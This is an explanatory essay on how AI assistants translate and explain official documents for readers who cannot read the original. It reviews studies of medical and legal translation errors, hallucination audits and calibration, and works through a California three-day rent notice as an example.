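# How an AI assistant should convey its confidence when it translates and explains documents the reader cannot read

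## When one assistant both translates and explains a document

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can translate and explain a document that someone pastes in or photographs. People bring these assistants official papers in languages they cannot read, such as court papers, hospital discharge instructions, leases and letters from immigration authorities. They tend to want to know both what the document says and what they have to do. The same assistant answers both questions, and the person asking (the "reader") cannot check either answer against the original document (the "source text"). The reader has little to judge the answers by except how confident they sound, so it matters a good deal whether that confidence is justified.

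### Who the readers are

The US federal government classes anyone who speaks English less than "very well" as having limited English proficiency. *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, puts their number at 27.6 million, about 8.7% of the population over the age of five. Census figures for 2025 are similar. According to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, 74.2 million people spoke another language at home and 63.1% of them spoke English "very well", which leaves about 27 million who did not. More than half of the people with limited English in 2023 were US citizens, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Shrinking Federal Role, State and Local Governments Step Up Efforts*. These totals are only a rough guide to who can read a summons, because the census asks people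 to rate their own spoken English, and many who speak English easily would struggle to read one.

The documents are often ordinary ones, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights gives a lease, a consent form and a government notice as examples. Misreading them can still have serious consequences. The Commission cites an Illinois study of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in which people with limited English were over five times more likely than others to lose their coverage at renewal, partly because the renewal letters came in English.

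Hospitals send people home with written instructions on medicines, wound care and when to come back. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* covers 200 sets of these instructions and reports that only 8% of the patients who preferred a language other than English received their personalized instructions in that language. One obstacle is the time translation takes. Professional translation can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports that it more commonly takes several days, which is too long for a patient going home the same day.

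The stakes are even higher in immigration matters. *Transient Non-Use* (2026), a study of how people in migration lose access to information, describes US procedures so fragmented that misinterpreting one document could lead to penalties, detention or deportation. One participant recalled a room full of people comparing what officials had explained to them. The officials had explained nothing, and the only word everyone had understood was *¡Firme!* ("Sign!"). Alvarado (2025) points out in *Don't Speak English?* that criminal defendants don't have time to learn the language before their cases proceed either.

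People who cannot read a document find their own ways to translate it. For *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, Tse, Squires and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers of chronically ill children in Northern California. Fifteen had not finished high school, and 17 read English "not well" or "not at all". Their hospital's online portal had Spanish menus, but the clinical notes and medication instructions were in English. Fourteen of the caregivers used machine translation on the English text, and ten asked their children or other relatives. One used a second phone to photograph the screen of the first.

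Another caregiver put a note about a son's liver into a translation tool and read that something was very seriously wrong. This was frightening enough that the caregiver searched further and found that the tool had made a mistake. If the tool had turned a serious finding into a mild one, nothing in the Spanish translation would have prompted a second look.

### How widely people use the tools

*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use Google's translation services each month, translating about a trillion words. The most common language pair is English to Spanish, and the most common phrase is "Thank you". The trillion words include many menus and greetings. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, a general assistant, also has more than a billion users, though this counts all uses and not only translation.

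The evidence is thinner on how much assistant use is translation. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 37,845 Australian conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 and found that translation was the most frequent of its detailed categories. The users had agreed to have their chats logged in exchange for free access, so they may not resemble other Australian users. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults, and the same share of Hispanic adults, use AI chatbots.

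Two older surveys cover more relevant settings, including health care and law. *Tools for Translation*, from Toronto Metropolitan University, found that immigrants in Quebec in 2023 used machine translation more than Canadian-born people did and trusted it more. Respondents' uses included legal and health care matters. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed 2,520 British workers in health and social care, law, policing and the emergency services, and found that 33% had used machine translation at work. These users were highly satisfied with it and confident in their ability to use it, though training at work seldom mentioned it.

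These figures show that nearly everyone who might ask an AI assistant what to do next about a court paper has access to one, but they don't separately count the people who do.

### A notice to a tenant

The notice below is invented. The tenant who receives it lives in California and reads only Spanish.

> Pay $1,800 or quit the premises within three days. You may instead pay in six biweekly payments of $300 by signing below.

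The notice invites a signature, and its two sentences contain three difficulties. "Quit" has a legal sense here, to leave, but in everyday English it more often means to stop doing something or to resign from a job. "Three days" is easy to put into Spanish, but how to count the days, and what happens when they run out, depends on law that isn't in the notice. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. The total doesn't show which is meant, because six payments of $300 come to $1,800 either way, but the last payment falls two and a half weeks after the first on one reading and ten weeks after it on the other.

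### Two jobs

When the tenant photographs this notice and asks for help, the assistant takes on two jobs. It translates the notice into Spanish, and it explains what the notice means for this tenant and what it requires of them. When people do this work, a translator often does the first job and a lawyer the second.

Someone who knows both languages can check a translation against the source text. The accuracy of an explanation also depends on things outside the text, such as local law and the person's circumstances, and the person may not know which facts matter. Lind (2026), in *The Throughline*, gives the example of someone hoping to claim asylum in the United States who does not know that applications generally fail if the applicant has been in the country for more than a year. That person has no reason to mention their date of arrival. Lind argues that a chatbot has no way to detect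 that a relevant detail is missing, and that its confident tone does not signal the omission.

A correct translation does not guarantee that the reader understands the document. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a randomized trial in London, healthy Bengali- and Sylheti-speaking adults with limited English read either a machine or a professional translation of a booklet about cancer drugs. Only 19 of 121 then understood the intent of the treatment. The type of translation made no difference to this, although the machine version contained 11 errors that changed the meaning and the professional version contained one. This does not show that the 11 errors were harmless, since they may have fallen in passages unrelated to the question. But most people missed the central point even with the professional version, so they needed an explanation as well as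 an accurate translation.

That need is a decent argument for letting one assistant do both jobs, but it makes the explanation harder to check. Suppose the assistant tells a tenant that they have thirty days. A tenant who reads English looks at the notice, sees "three", and stops trusting the explanation. They would probably miss a mistake about how the law counts days, but being able to read the notice still limits how far the explanation can depart from it unnoticed.

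A tenant who reads only Spanish has only the assistant's version of the page. If the translation correctly has "three days" but the explanation has thirty, the tenant may notice the discrepancy. If both have thirty, the agreement looks like confirmation to the tenant, even though a single misreading produced both.

*Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which fluent output gave people a false signal that a translation was reliable. It argues that the overconfident tone of large language models, the systems behind today's assistants, amplifies this effect. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, told the BBC that errors are much harder to detect now that machine output sounds natural, as reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Bereuter can check the source text when a sentence seems off, which a reader who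 doesn't know the language can't do.

### Senders and readers

A sender who relies on a translation knows the source text, usually because they wrote it, but cannot read the translation. A reader can read the translation but not the source text. Savoldi and colleagues make this distinction only in a footnote, which separates users who want to communicate from those who want the gist of a foreign text, but it deserves more space in a discussion of confidence.

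A witness who writes to a foreign court in their own language is a sender. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a British immigration case of this general kind, in which ChatGPT had translated a witness's letter and the tribunal had to consider how much weight to give it. A sender cannot vouch for the English, but they know what they meant. They can shorten a sentence that the assistant might mistranslate, and they can translate the result back into their own language to check whether the meaning has changed. If the assistant asks whether "biweekly" means twice a week or every two weeks, they can answer.

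The tenant can do none of this, because they did not write the notice, cannot reword it and do not know what the landlord meant. Translating the Spanish back into English would only give them two English texts they cannot compare. They can spot nonsense in the Spanish and check it against what they know of their own affairs, such as how much rent they owe, but they will miss an error that makes sense and fits those facts. Gabe Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the Taipei Times (2023) the same about asylum cases, where a mistake is very likely to go unnoticed when the person speaks only one language.

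In a conversation, a nurse using a translation app is the sender when giving instructions and the reader when the patient replies, and either of them can ask again if an answer seems odd. Someone reading a notice on a door has no one to ask. Findings about senders, or about people talking face to face, therefore only partly apply to someone reading a document.

### Calibration and reliance

Colliander reports that François Yvon, a research director at the French research agency CNRS, told the BBC that the real breakthrough will come when translation systems can also indicate when they are unsure. Two ideas, one about the assistant and one about the reader, help in judging whether a system does this well.

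Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often its statements are right. If a well-calibrated assistant makes 100 statements with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. An assistant that gets only 70 right is overconfident. One that gets 99 right is underconfident, and readers may ignore help they could have used. Because calibration describes the whole batch, readers can't use it to tell which ten statements are wrong, or whether the errors concern the letterhead or the deadline. A critical error, one that could harm the reader by changing what they do, can matter more than nine minor errors in a letterhead.

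Reliance is appropriate when the reader acts on correct output and does not act on wrong output. Acting on wrong output is over-reliance. A reader who acts on all of the same 100 statements acts on ten errors, while rejecting them all avoids those errors but loses 90 correct answers, which is hardly better for someone with three days to respond. To do better than either, the reader needs a way to tell the doubtful statements from the safe ones, and a uniform 90% does not provide one.

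Even when an assistant states its doubt accurately, the reader can skip past it or read "probably" as "yes". A single confidence level for the tenant's whole notice would also be of little use, however accurate. Any competent translation will almost certainly get the $1,800 figure right, but the tenant needs to know before signing that the meaning of "biweekly" and the date on which the three days end are uncertain.

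## Translation errors and which of them do harm

An assistant translating the tenant's notice could leave out the offer of six payments or choose the wrong sense of "quit". It could write thirteen days for three, or drop a "not" if the notice had one. It could also add a late fee that the landlord never mentioned. Translators call these errors omission, mistranslation and addition, and they check numbers and negation closely because a small slip there can reverse an instruction. Researchers call an addition a hallucination when a language model invents it.

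### Which errors count as critical

Many translation errors are harmless, so counting the dangerous ones requires a definition. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* provides one for professional translators marking up machine output. It lists five kinds of critical error: changes to hateful or violent language, to health and safety information, to names, to negation or sentiment, and to numbers, dates and units. For example, "wash your hands" becomes "shake hands", or a meeting at 8am moves to 8pm. Replacing "possibly" with "with certainty" also counts, so a translation can be critically wrong only because it expresses more certainty than the original. The grammar mistake in "They was expecting a report" does not count, and neither does converting 0 Celsius to 32 Fahrenheit.

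These five categories only approximate harm. They include a wrong date in a letterhead, which doesn't harm the tenant, but none of them clearly covers a misreading of "quit", which could lead to the tenant losing their home. Someone grading single sentences can only guess what the reader would do.

Graders often score a translation's fluency and adequacy separately. Fluency is how well the translation reads in its own language, and adequacy is how accurately and completely it conveys the content of the source. "The meeting is at 8pm" is fluent, but wrong if the source has 8am. "Read these instructions careful" is clumsy but adequate. A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge only fluency.

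### A test on real hospital instructions

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, a 2025 study from Seattle Children's Hospital, comes closer to measuring harm than most studies. It tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation engine rather than a chatbot. The hospital's language staff had preferred the engine to a Microsoft large language model after comparing them on two instructions per language. Its informatics leaders did too, because they feared that a language model would invent content in papers meant for patients.

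The researchers took 34 instructions that the hospital had issued, with a median length of 243 words, and divided them into 148 sections. Both the engine and professional translators translated all of them into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. Other professional translators scored the results without knowing which were machine translations, and the same person scored both versions of each instruction.

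One of the scores rated the likely effect of errors on care, from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect), and scores of 1 to 3 counted as clinically important. One translation that scored 1 told families to check before each feeding that the "test tube" was in the right place. The English had "nasogastric tube", which carries food through the nose to the stomach. Another translation kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the next line, about taking rescue medication. A warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry" and scored 2. In a list of reasons to call the cardiologist, an unintelligible word replaced "limping" and scored 3. "Excessive sleeping" for "lethargy" scored 4, so it did not count as clinically important.

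The scale measures how much harm an error could do, not whether the reader would notice it. Most people would realize that "changes in poetry" was an error, but nobody would notice the missing line about medication, because the remaining text reads normally.

The table gives the share of sections, and of whole instructions, with at least one clinically important error.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
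|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The figures for whole instructions are closer to what families experience, since they take home the whole sheet. An instruction had a little over four sections on average, which is enough to raise the Spanish figure for machine translation from 7% of sections to 24% of instructions. The difference between machine and professional translation into Spanish (eight instructions against four) was not statistically significant, but 34 instructions are too few to rule out a real difference.

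I would treat the absolute percentages with some caution.

The professionals' figure for Chinese instructions was only 59%, which suggests that the scale was strict, and most scores rested on one person's judgment. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human graders of translations had low agreement, which varied with the language, the subject and the marking scheme. The gap between machine and professional translations is more reliable than the scores themselves, because a strict grader was equally strict with both.

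Fluency was a poor guide to harm. The engine's Spanish was noticeably less fluent than the professionals' (3.82 against 4.20 out of 5) but about as safe (4.66 against 4.69). Its Somali scored only 2.08 for fluency, so a Somali reader would have had reason to suspect errors. An assistant that writes more fluent Somali removes that warning, whether or not it makes fewer errors.

The hospital also tried to improve the engine with translations it had already approved. It had 1,917 such documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, and only the Vietnamese output got better. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali, the language the engine translated worst.

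### General assistants on medical texts

Many readers will use a general assistant rather than a hospital's translation engine. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate that were publicly available in September 2024. Each tool translated four short instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and hospital translators scored the output without knowing which tool had produced it. The overall averages were close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5. The clearest difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

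Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful versions of two instructions in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none, and no tool produced any in Vietnamese. The potential harm often came from acronyms that the tools mistranslated or left unexplained.

That is a good result for ChatGPT-4, but it rests on only twelve translations. A tool that made a harmful error in one out of six translations would still produce twelve with no harmful errors about 11% of the time. The clean Vietnamese result also doesn't invalidate Seattle's 41%, because the instructions ChatGPT-4 translated were only 65 to 109 words long, a doctor wrote them for the study, and one translator judged each language.

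The evidence for Spanish is stronger. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 real free-text instructions written by doctors. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters reviewed the translations. One reviewer objected to the use of *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion" in one translation, but the team then decided that the term was acceptable. Even with no bad translations in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several rounds, which someone photographing a letter at home will not do.

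Translation accuracy depends on the difficulty of the text as well as the language. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky et al., 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, and up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. Russian is a widely used language, so the likelier cause was the doctors' English, which had long sentences with several clauses and odd uses of words.

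Newer models may have narrowed the gap between languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 medical documents. The models translated the documents into eight languages and then back into English, and software scored how close the meaning was to the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Tagalog scored 0.950 and Haitian Creole 0.955, although both have little text online for models to learn from. Spanish scored 0.954 and Vietnamese 0.953. The study found no statistically significant difference between the widely used languages and the two with little text.

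This kind of score can stay high when a translation contains a critical error, because a long leaflet that loses one "not" is still very similar to the original. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss an invented dose or a "take" that should be "do not take". The documents were also public leaflets on vaccines and cancer, which the models may have seen in training along with their professional translations. On a different score, which compared the output with professional translations, the widely used languages did score higher (0.879 against 0.837). The results are encouraging about general quality in Haitian Creole, but they don't measure how often dangerous errors occur.

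Checking for one specific error is more informative, provided the checker knows both languages. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* looked for confusion of left and right in 15 translations by DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found none. This is reassuring because such a mistake could direct a surgeon or a patient to the wrong breast, although 15 is again a small number.

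Current models still fail on some simple sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most leading systems get wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all put it into Czech with a word for female nurses, although "men's" shows that the nurses are men. Three systems can therefore agree on the same wrong reading. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations of it failed, so failure rates on this collection don't describe ordinary use, as Zouhar and colleagues point out.

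### How often models invent content

Seattle's informatics leaders worried most that AI translations would invent content, and one widely reported study seems to support them. Slator's trade article *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reported that even top models "continue to hallucinate frequently". The study does give hallucination rates of 33% and higher, but interpreting them requires knowing how the researchers chose the sentences.

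Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, began with about four million English texts and 11 widely used target languages. Four models each translated all the texts, producing about 16 million translations. Three models acting as judges searched these for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked what they found. The researchers kept 5,435 confirmed cases, or about one in 3,000 translations. They then gave the source texts of those cases to 17 models. Most hallucinated on 33% to 58% of the texts, and one small model did so on 84%.

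So a rate of 33% means that a model failed on a third of the texts that had already made some model fail. Across all the texts, the rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for those shorter than 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, then rose again with length. This matters for official papers, which have many short headings and form labels and sometimes run to dozens of pages.

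The study also defines hallucination broadly, to include output in the wrong language, text left in English and endless repetition, all of which a reader can see. Plausible additions are the dangerous kind. One model translated a sentence about getting a television box for upstairs and added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Additions made up 69% of the hallucinations from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while a similar share of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations were output in the wrong language.

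It isn't clear that a dedicated translation engine is less likely to invent text. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) measured a hallucination rate of 0.127% for a language model specialized in translation and 1.73% for an older dedicated system. Further training reduced the language model's rate to 0.005%. Neither system is the one Seattle used, and neither is a general assistant. A general assistant has more room to add things because people also ask it to explain. But for translation alone, invention seems rare in widely used languages, and a wrong meaning or a missing line is probably a bigger concern for the reader.

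### Ordinary words with a legal sense

Many words in legal documents also have an everyday meaning, and a translation can use the wrong meaning without showing any sign of the error. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide the legal effect of one such mistake. A state trooper had stopped Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on the patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen.

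Wolting testified that he had asked either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate turned the first into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* means to look for something, and according to the court's opinion, Google Translate translated the sentence back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora said yes, and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

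The court suppressed the evidence because the government had not shown that Cruz-Zamora understood what he was agreeing to. According to an interpreter who reviewed the recording, he had said nine times that he didn't understand. Nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed. He could not check the Spanish and had relied on the answers seeming to fit his questions.

The government argued that Wolting had trusted the tool in good faith. The court replied that it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when Wolting had more reliable options. It distinguished a Texas case in which an officer had also used *buscar*. That officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk, so there was other evidence that the driver understood.

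The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) recounts a Pennsylvania case with much worse output, in which a trooper used Google Translate on a phone to question Vismani Canales Carmenates. One answer came out as something about "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper carried on, even though this was obviously nonsense and he had professionally translated consent forms in his car. In 2021 the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld the suppression of the evidence.

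The same article describes a fluent error that police acted on. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for hours, reportedly without having an Arabic speaker look at the original.

Cristina Llop, a legal expert, reviewed live translations between legal services staff and the people they were helping, and found a range of errors. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* lists several. "Trial" became "test", a "due date" became the date on which someone would give birth, and a person charged with battery was "loaded with a case of batteries". These are strange enough in context that many people would ask again. "Warrant" became "court order", which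 is more worrying because it sounds right and makes the document seem less serious than it is.

Translating Spanish into English caused different problems. *Su* can mean "your", "his", "her" or "their", so it was sometimes unclear who owned a property or who was accusing whom. *Me maltrata* can mean that either a man or a woman mistreats the speaker, but the software defaulted to "he". In such cases the Spanish is ambiguous, and the reader can't tell that from the translation.

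Giving the software a glossary fixed some errors and caused others. After it learned to translate "address" as a mailing address, it used that meaning even in "What issue do you want to address?" The entry for a "will", the legal document, interfered with sentences such as "I will send you this form." A glossary supplies the legal sense of a word, but the software still has to determine from context whether that sense applies.

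Language models are better placed to do that. *TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) tested 13 of them on judgments from Hong Kong's highest court. GPT-4o averaged 72.65 out of 100 on two automatic quality scores when working alone, and 88.45 in a system that looked up legal terms, kept track of earlier sentences and reviewed its own drafts. The same model can therefore do much better or worse depending on its setup. These scores are again automatic, though, and they don't show how many errors would have changed a reader's decision.

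Government use has produced complaints but, so far, little evidence for estimating an error rate. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced the wider release of the government's own AI translation tool, GCtranslate, in June. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. Estimating a rate also requires knowing how much text the tool translated and how serious the errors were. The reports are still a useful warning, because English and French are about as well supported as any pair of languages. Many Canadian public servants also read both, so they can catch mistakes that the tenant could not.

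### "Quit" in the tenant's notice

A good Spanish translation of "quit the premises" would use *desalojar* or *desocupar*. If the assistant chose *renunciar* (to resign), the tenant would probably notice that something was wrong, as with the batteries. A more dangerous translation would tell the tenant to pay or "cancel the lease" within three days. Because that instruction makes sense, the tenant could believe that a letter to the landlord would be enough, and still be in the apartment when the three days ran out.

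A current assistant will probably get this right when it sees the whole sentence, because "the premises" rules out resigning and the phrase is standard. A mistake is more likely if the tenant photographs only a heading such as "Notice to quit", or if the photo cuts off part of the line. The assistant should then ask for the full page before it settles on a translation.

When the assistant can see the full page, it should translate "quit" as *desalojar* without a warning. The word has two dictionary senses but only one fits this sentence, so a warning would distract the tenant from "biweekly", which is unclear in the notice itself.

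### What error rate an assistant should assume

No single error rate covers all these cases. For Spanish medical instructions in complete sentences, an assistant using a strong recent model can reasonably assume that perhaps a few documents in a hundred contain critical errors. The 100 clean translations from Carreras Tartak and colleagues don't support a much lower figure.

An assistant should assume a higher error rate for Vietnamese, Chinese or Russian than for Spanish. The Seattle figures of 41% and 52% of sections came from one engine and a strict scale, so they may well be too high for the best current models. But the near-equal scores reported by Anyaegbuna and colleagues are no reason to assume that the gap between languages has closed for critical errors.

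Until someone has tested a model in Somali or another language with little training text, it is safer to assume that its translation of a document of ordinary length contains at least one error that matters. A good result from a large model does not carry over to a small one. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested medical answers in Hausa. It found all six of its models competent in English but warns against relying on the smaller ones in languages where nobody has evaluated them.

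Almost all of these tests covered translation from English into another language, which is the direction the tenant needs. There is less evidence for someone who reads English and has a lease in Japanese. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review in which errors were more common in translation into English and with non-European languages.

None of these studies measured how many translated notices, leases or immigration letters contain a critical error, so an assistant should not assume that the low rate for Spanish medical translations applies to them. It should expect errors above all in legal terms that look like everyday words and in short headings without context.

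The risk of a critical error also grows with the length of the document. If an assistant makes a critical error in 1% of sections, and the errors are independent, its translation of a 20-section lease has about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

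## Errors in explaining what a text requires

Even with a perfect translation of the notice, the tenant can get the deadline wrong. *En un plazo de tres días* is an exact translation of "within three days", but the tenant can't tell from the notice, in either language, which day that means.

### Counting the three days

Section 1161 of California's Code of Civil Procedure sets out when a landlord can go to court to evict a tenant. For unpaid rent, it requires "three days' notice, excluding Saturdays and Sundays and other judicial holidays", as worded in a 2018 act (LegiScan, *CA AB2343*). A newer version of the section took effect on February 1, 2025 (FindLaw, *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, 2025). The rule for rent stayed the same, according to a summary of existing law in the record of a 2025 bill on the website of CalMatters, a California news organization.

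The day the tenant receives the notice doesn't count either. *Lamanna v. Vognar* (1993), a California appellate decision available on Justia, explains that the landlord can't file a case until three full days have passed after that day.

Suppose the landlord hands over the notice on a Friday. Saturday and Sunday don't count, so Monday is the first day and the tenant has until the end of Wednesday to pay. If Monday is a court holiday, the tenant has until Thursday. Tahoe MLS, a property listing service, used the same Friday example when the weekend rule was new and also arrived at Wednesday.

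An assistant with a flawless translation could still give several other answers. If it counts Friday as the first day and includes the weekend, it gets Sunday. If it uses the rule that applied before September 2019, which law firm pages such as Weintraub's *Time to Get Down to Business* still describe alongside the new one, it gets Monday. It might answer "fourteen days" if it finds a page about SB 436, a bill that would lengthen the period. Tenants Together's *State Legislation* (2026) listed that bill in June as having passed only the state Senate.

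How the days are counted also depends on the reason for the notice. Hanson Bridgett's *New Timing Requirements for Certain California Eviction Actions Take Effect September 1* (2019) says that the weekend exclusion does not apply to three-day notices under subdivision 4 of the same section. That subdivision covers nuisance, unlawful use and forbidden subletting, and the text on Counsel Stack requires only "three days' notice to quit". A tenant who received one of those notices on a Friday and counted the days as if it were about rent would expect to have until Wednesday, but the period could end on Monday.

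A tenant given too early a deadline might take out a bad loan or leave the apartment, and one given too late a deadline could lose the chance to pay and stay. The assistant also has to explain what happens when the period ends. According to CalMatters' summary, the landlord may then file a court case to get the property back, so an assistant would be wrong to tell the tenant that someone will come to remove them on Thursday. The next document would be a court summons. Western Center (2025), an advocacy group, reports that California's courts must translate the summons form into Spanish and four other languages by January 1, 2027, but that requirement does not cover the landlord's notice.

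To give the right date, the assistant needs to know that the tenant lives in California, that the notice is about rent, and when the tenant received it. The date of receipt isn't in the notice, so the assistant has to ask for it.

### How a hallucination audit works

Researchers measure these errors with audits. They write a set of questions, put the same ones to each system, and have experts grade the answers. In law, the experts usually grade separately whether the answer is correct and whether the cited source supports it.

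Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call an answer "grounded" if its main claims cite sources that support them, "misgrounded" if the sources don't support them or don't apply, and "ungrounded" if it cites no sources for them. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, which is broader than the everyday sense of making something up.

The table applies these definitions to the tenant's Friday notice.

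| Assistant's answer | Source it cites | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by Wednesday | Section 1161, subdivision 2 (rent) | Accurate |
| Pay by Wednesday | Section 1161, subdivision 4 (nuisance) | Hallucinated, because misgrounded |
| Pay by Wednesday | None | Incomplete, because ungrounded |
| Pay by Monday | Any | Hallucinated, because incorrect |
| Declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

The first three answers would all lead the tenant to the right day, but only one scores as accurate, so the hallucination rate differs from the rate of harmful answers. A misgrounded answer is still a bad sign, because an assistant that relies on the wrong rule will be wrong whenever the two rules give different dates.

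A real citation to the right section can still fail to support an answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should ask whether the authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and forum. The pre-2019 text of section 1161 fails that test because, although genuine, it gives the tenant a wrong date.

### The audit of 2024

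Magesh and colleagues tested three products for lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of legal documents and gives the results to a language model along with the question. Vendors had promoted this method as a way to avoid hallucinations almost entirely.

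The researchers wrote or adapted 162 of their 202 questions and took the other 40 word for word from LegalBench, a set of legal tests for language models, and from practice material for the bar exam. The full set had 80 general legal research questions, 70 that depended on a particular place or time, 30 that asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 that contained a false premise. The researchers preregistered the study by depositing the questions publicly before running the test, so they could not pick questions afterwards based on how badly the tools had done.

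Legal experts graded every answer by hand. To check whether the grades depended on who gave them, another expert scored 48 of the answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77, indicating substantial agreement. The two experts still differed on about one answer in seven.

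Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65%. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on only 19%, because it gave incomplete answers to 62%. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to include a false statement.

Some of the errors resemble ones that could harm a tenant. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that supposedly made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", which would mean that a court could not excuse missing them. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited a real case in which the state's supreme court had struck the ban down. Someone who opened the case would find the ban there and would have to read on to learn that it was no longer law.

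### Whether the 2024 figures still hold

Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, calls the study behind these figures "very nice" but "old and outdated" in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, which the legal research site LLRX carried in May 2026. Charlotin considers it "foolish and cringe" to cite the study against vendors in 2026. It did not cover the newest models even when it came out, and Charlotin says both legal products and general assistants are now much better.

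Charlotin doesn't think the problem is solved, though. According to the article, vendors withdrew their strongest promises. LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post from "Hallucination-Free" citations to "Trustworthy" ones, and a lawyer who had relied on the original promise was fined $3,500.

The objection is a good reason not to tell a tenant today that an assistant is wrong 17% to 33% of the time, but Charlotin doesn't offer a newer rate.

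*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides more recent figures. The study analyzed eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models, on 317 questions. The questions covered the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. The study split each answer into individual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence did not support it.

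The best system paired a keyword search with GPT-5. On the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinations, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one because each answer averaged about 18 claims. Its answers on the civil code were shorter, and 8.3% contained a hallucination. The weakest systems, built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, hallucinated in nearly half of their answers.

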